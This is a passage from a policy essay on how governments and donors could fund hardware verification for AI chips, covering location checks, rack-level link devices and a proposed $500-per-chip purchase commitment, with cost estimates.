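Grants have funded most work on verification hardware so far. Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors, invited proposals for location checks and for devices that limit the links between chips, with a budget of $2 million to $10 million (*Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)*). *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, which announces the same call, sets a target of locating chips to within about 100 to 500 km while resisting faked replies. This target would work almost unchanged as a prize specification.

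Supporters disagree about whether companies would buy such hardware without a subsidy. IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* argues that they would, because developers want to prove claims about their models without revealing secrets and customers want to know that they are getting the model they paid for. It compares today's AI market to the used-car market before odometers, when buyers couldn't tell how far a car had travelled. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) expects the market to underinvest in assurance research that has no immediate commercial use. Both can be right, because a customer who wants proof of which model answered a question has no reason to pay for hardware that reports training runs to a foreign inspector.

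Few companies can put a feature inside a leading AI chip, and Nvidia is the most important of them. An outside team could therefore win an open prize for such a feature and still need Nvidia to adopt its design. External sensors and devices on network cables avoid this dependence, and a sponsor can more easily attract several competing makers of them.

Rivalry between states makes the problem worse. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over suspected "backdoors" in its H20 chip, after US lawmakers proposed tracking exported chips. A feature that one government pays for can cost the maker sales in another country, which makes the private value b negative. The Chinese government would also put little trust in a test that only American laboratories run. The two governments would have to choose the testers together, or the design would have to be simple enough for each to build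 its own copy.

Laws can create some of the missing demand. In March 2026 a House committee approved the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. Illinois is the first US state to require annual independent audits of large frontier AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Auditors will want tools like the enclave tests, and vendors can now plan for customers. But an auditor who checks whether a company follows its own safety policies may not need to measure its chips.

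How useful the tools are also depends on who pays the auditor. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* cites the collapse of Enron, whose auditor depended on its fees, and proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund. That fund could also offer prizes or purchase promises for better tests, since it would have money and a use for the tests.

European law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, but regulators rely on the figures that companies report. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical way to check those figures. A regulator that required verified figures would immediately create buyers for a meter that measures training operations, but it can't reasonably do so until someone makes one.

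### A promise of $500 a chip

If several governments promised to pay $500 extra for each of the first million AI accelerators with an approved verification device, the full cost would be $500 million, a third of the pneumococcal fund. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told CNBC in March 2024 that a chip from its Blackwell generation would cost $30,000 to $40,000, so the payment would add 1.3 to 1.7 percent to the price.

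Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $740 billion on capital projects in 2026, according to figures Fortune reported that October. The whole promise comes to 0.07 percent of that. A million chips at $35,000 each would cost $35 billion, less than 5 percent of the total. Cost is therefore not a serious obstacle for governments, but $500 a chip may not matter much to the chip makers either.

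If designing the device costs $100 million and making each one costs $100, a maker that supplied all million chips would spend $200 million and come out $300 million ahead. If it normally earns $25,000 on each chip, losing 12,000 sales, or 1.2 percent, would wipe out that gain. Customers might leave because they distrust the device or because it slows the chip slightly. If the million chips represent a year's business, each week's delay to the product would also postpone about $670 million of sales.

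Makers of separate devices have no such sales to lose. Nvidia's large systems connect 72 chips in a rack, so $500 a chip would pay $36,000 for a device that limits or records a rack's outside links. A million chips would need about 14,000 such devices. At that price several firms might compete, and the promise would pay them to build production lines, which is what the pneumococcal promise did best.

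A sponsor would have to match the type of funding to the verification mechanism. Location checks need almost no new hardware, and Ansari estimates they would cost under $1 million, so a small prize or an ordinary contract would be enough. If Congress makes them compulsory, a subsidy would add nothing. On-chip meters are a long way off, so governments would probably need to fund research first and promise to buy later. Devices fitted to existing racks are the closest match to the kind of technology a purchase promise can speed up.

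A sponsor could hold back part of the $500 until a device had worked for a year in a real data centre, much as the American utilities did with their refrigerator prize. Under donychristie's formula, the sponsor would also set aside $25 million to $50 million to pay people who defeat the devices. For comparison, the Alignment Project's entire first round was worth about $36 million.

The first companies to take the subsidy would still be those with nothing to hide, since they lose little by accepting the device. A developer planning a secret training run would turn down $500 a chip. It would have plenty of other chips to use, because a million chips would fill only ten clusters of 100,000. Governments would need a law to get the devices onto the chips that matter most. The purchase promise could make such a law practical by producing a tested device at a known price, and the companies could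 then pay the extra 1 or 2 percent themselves.
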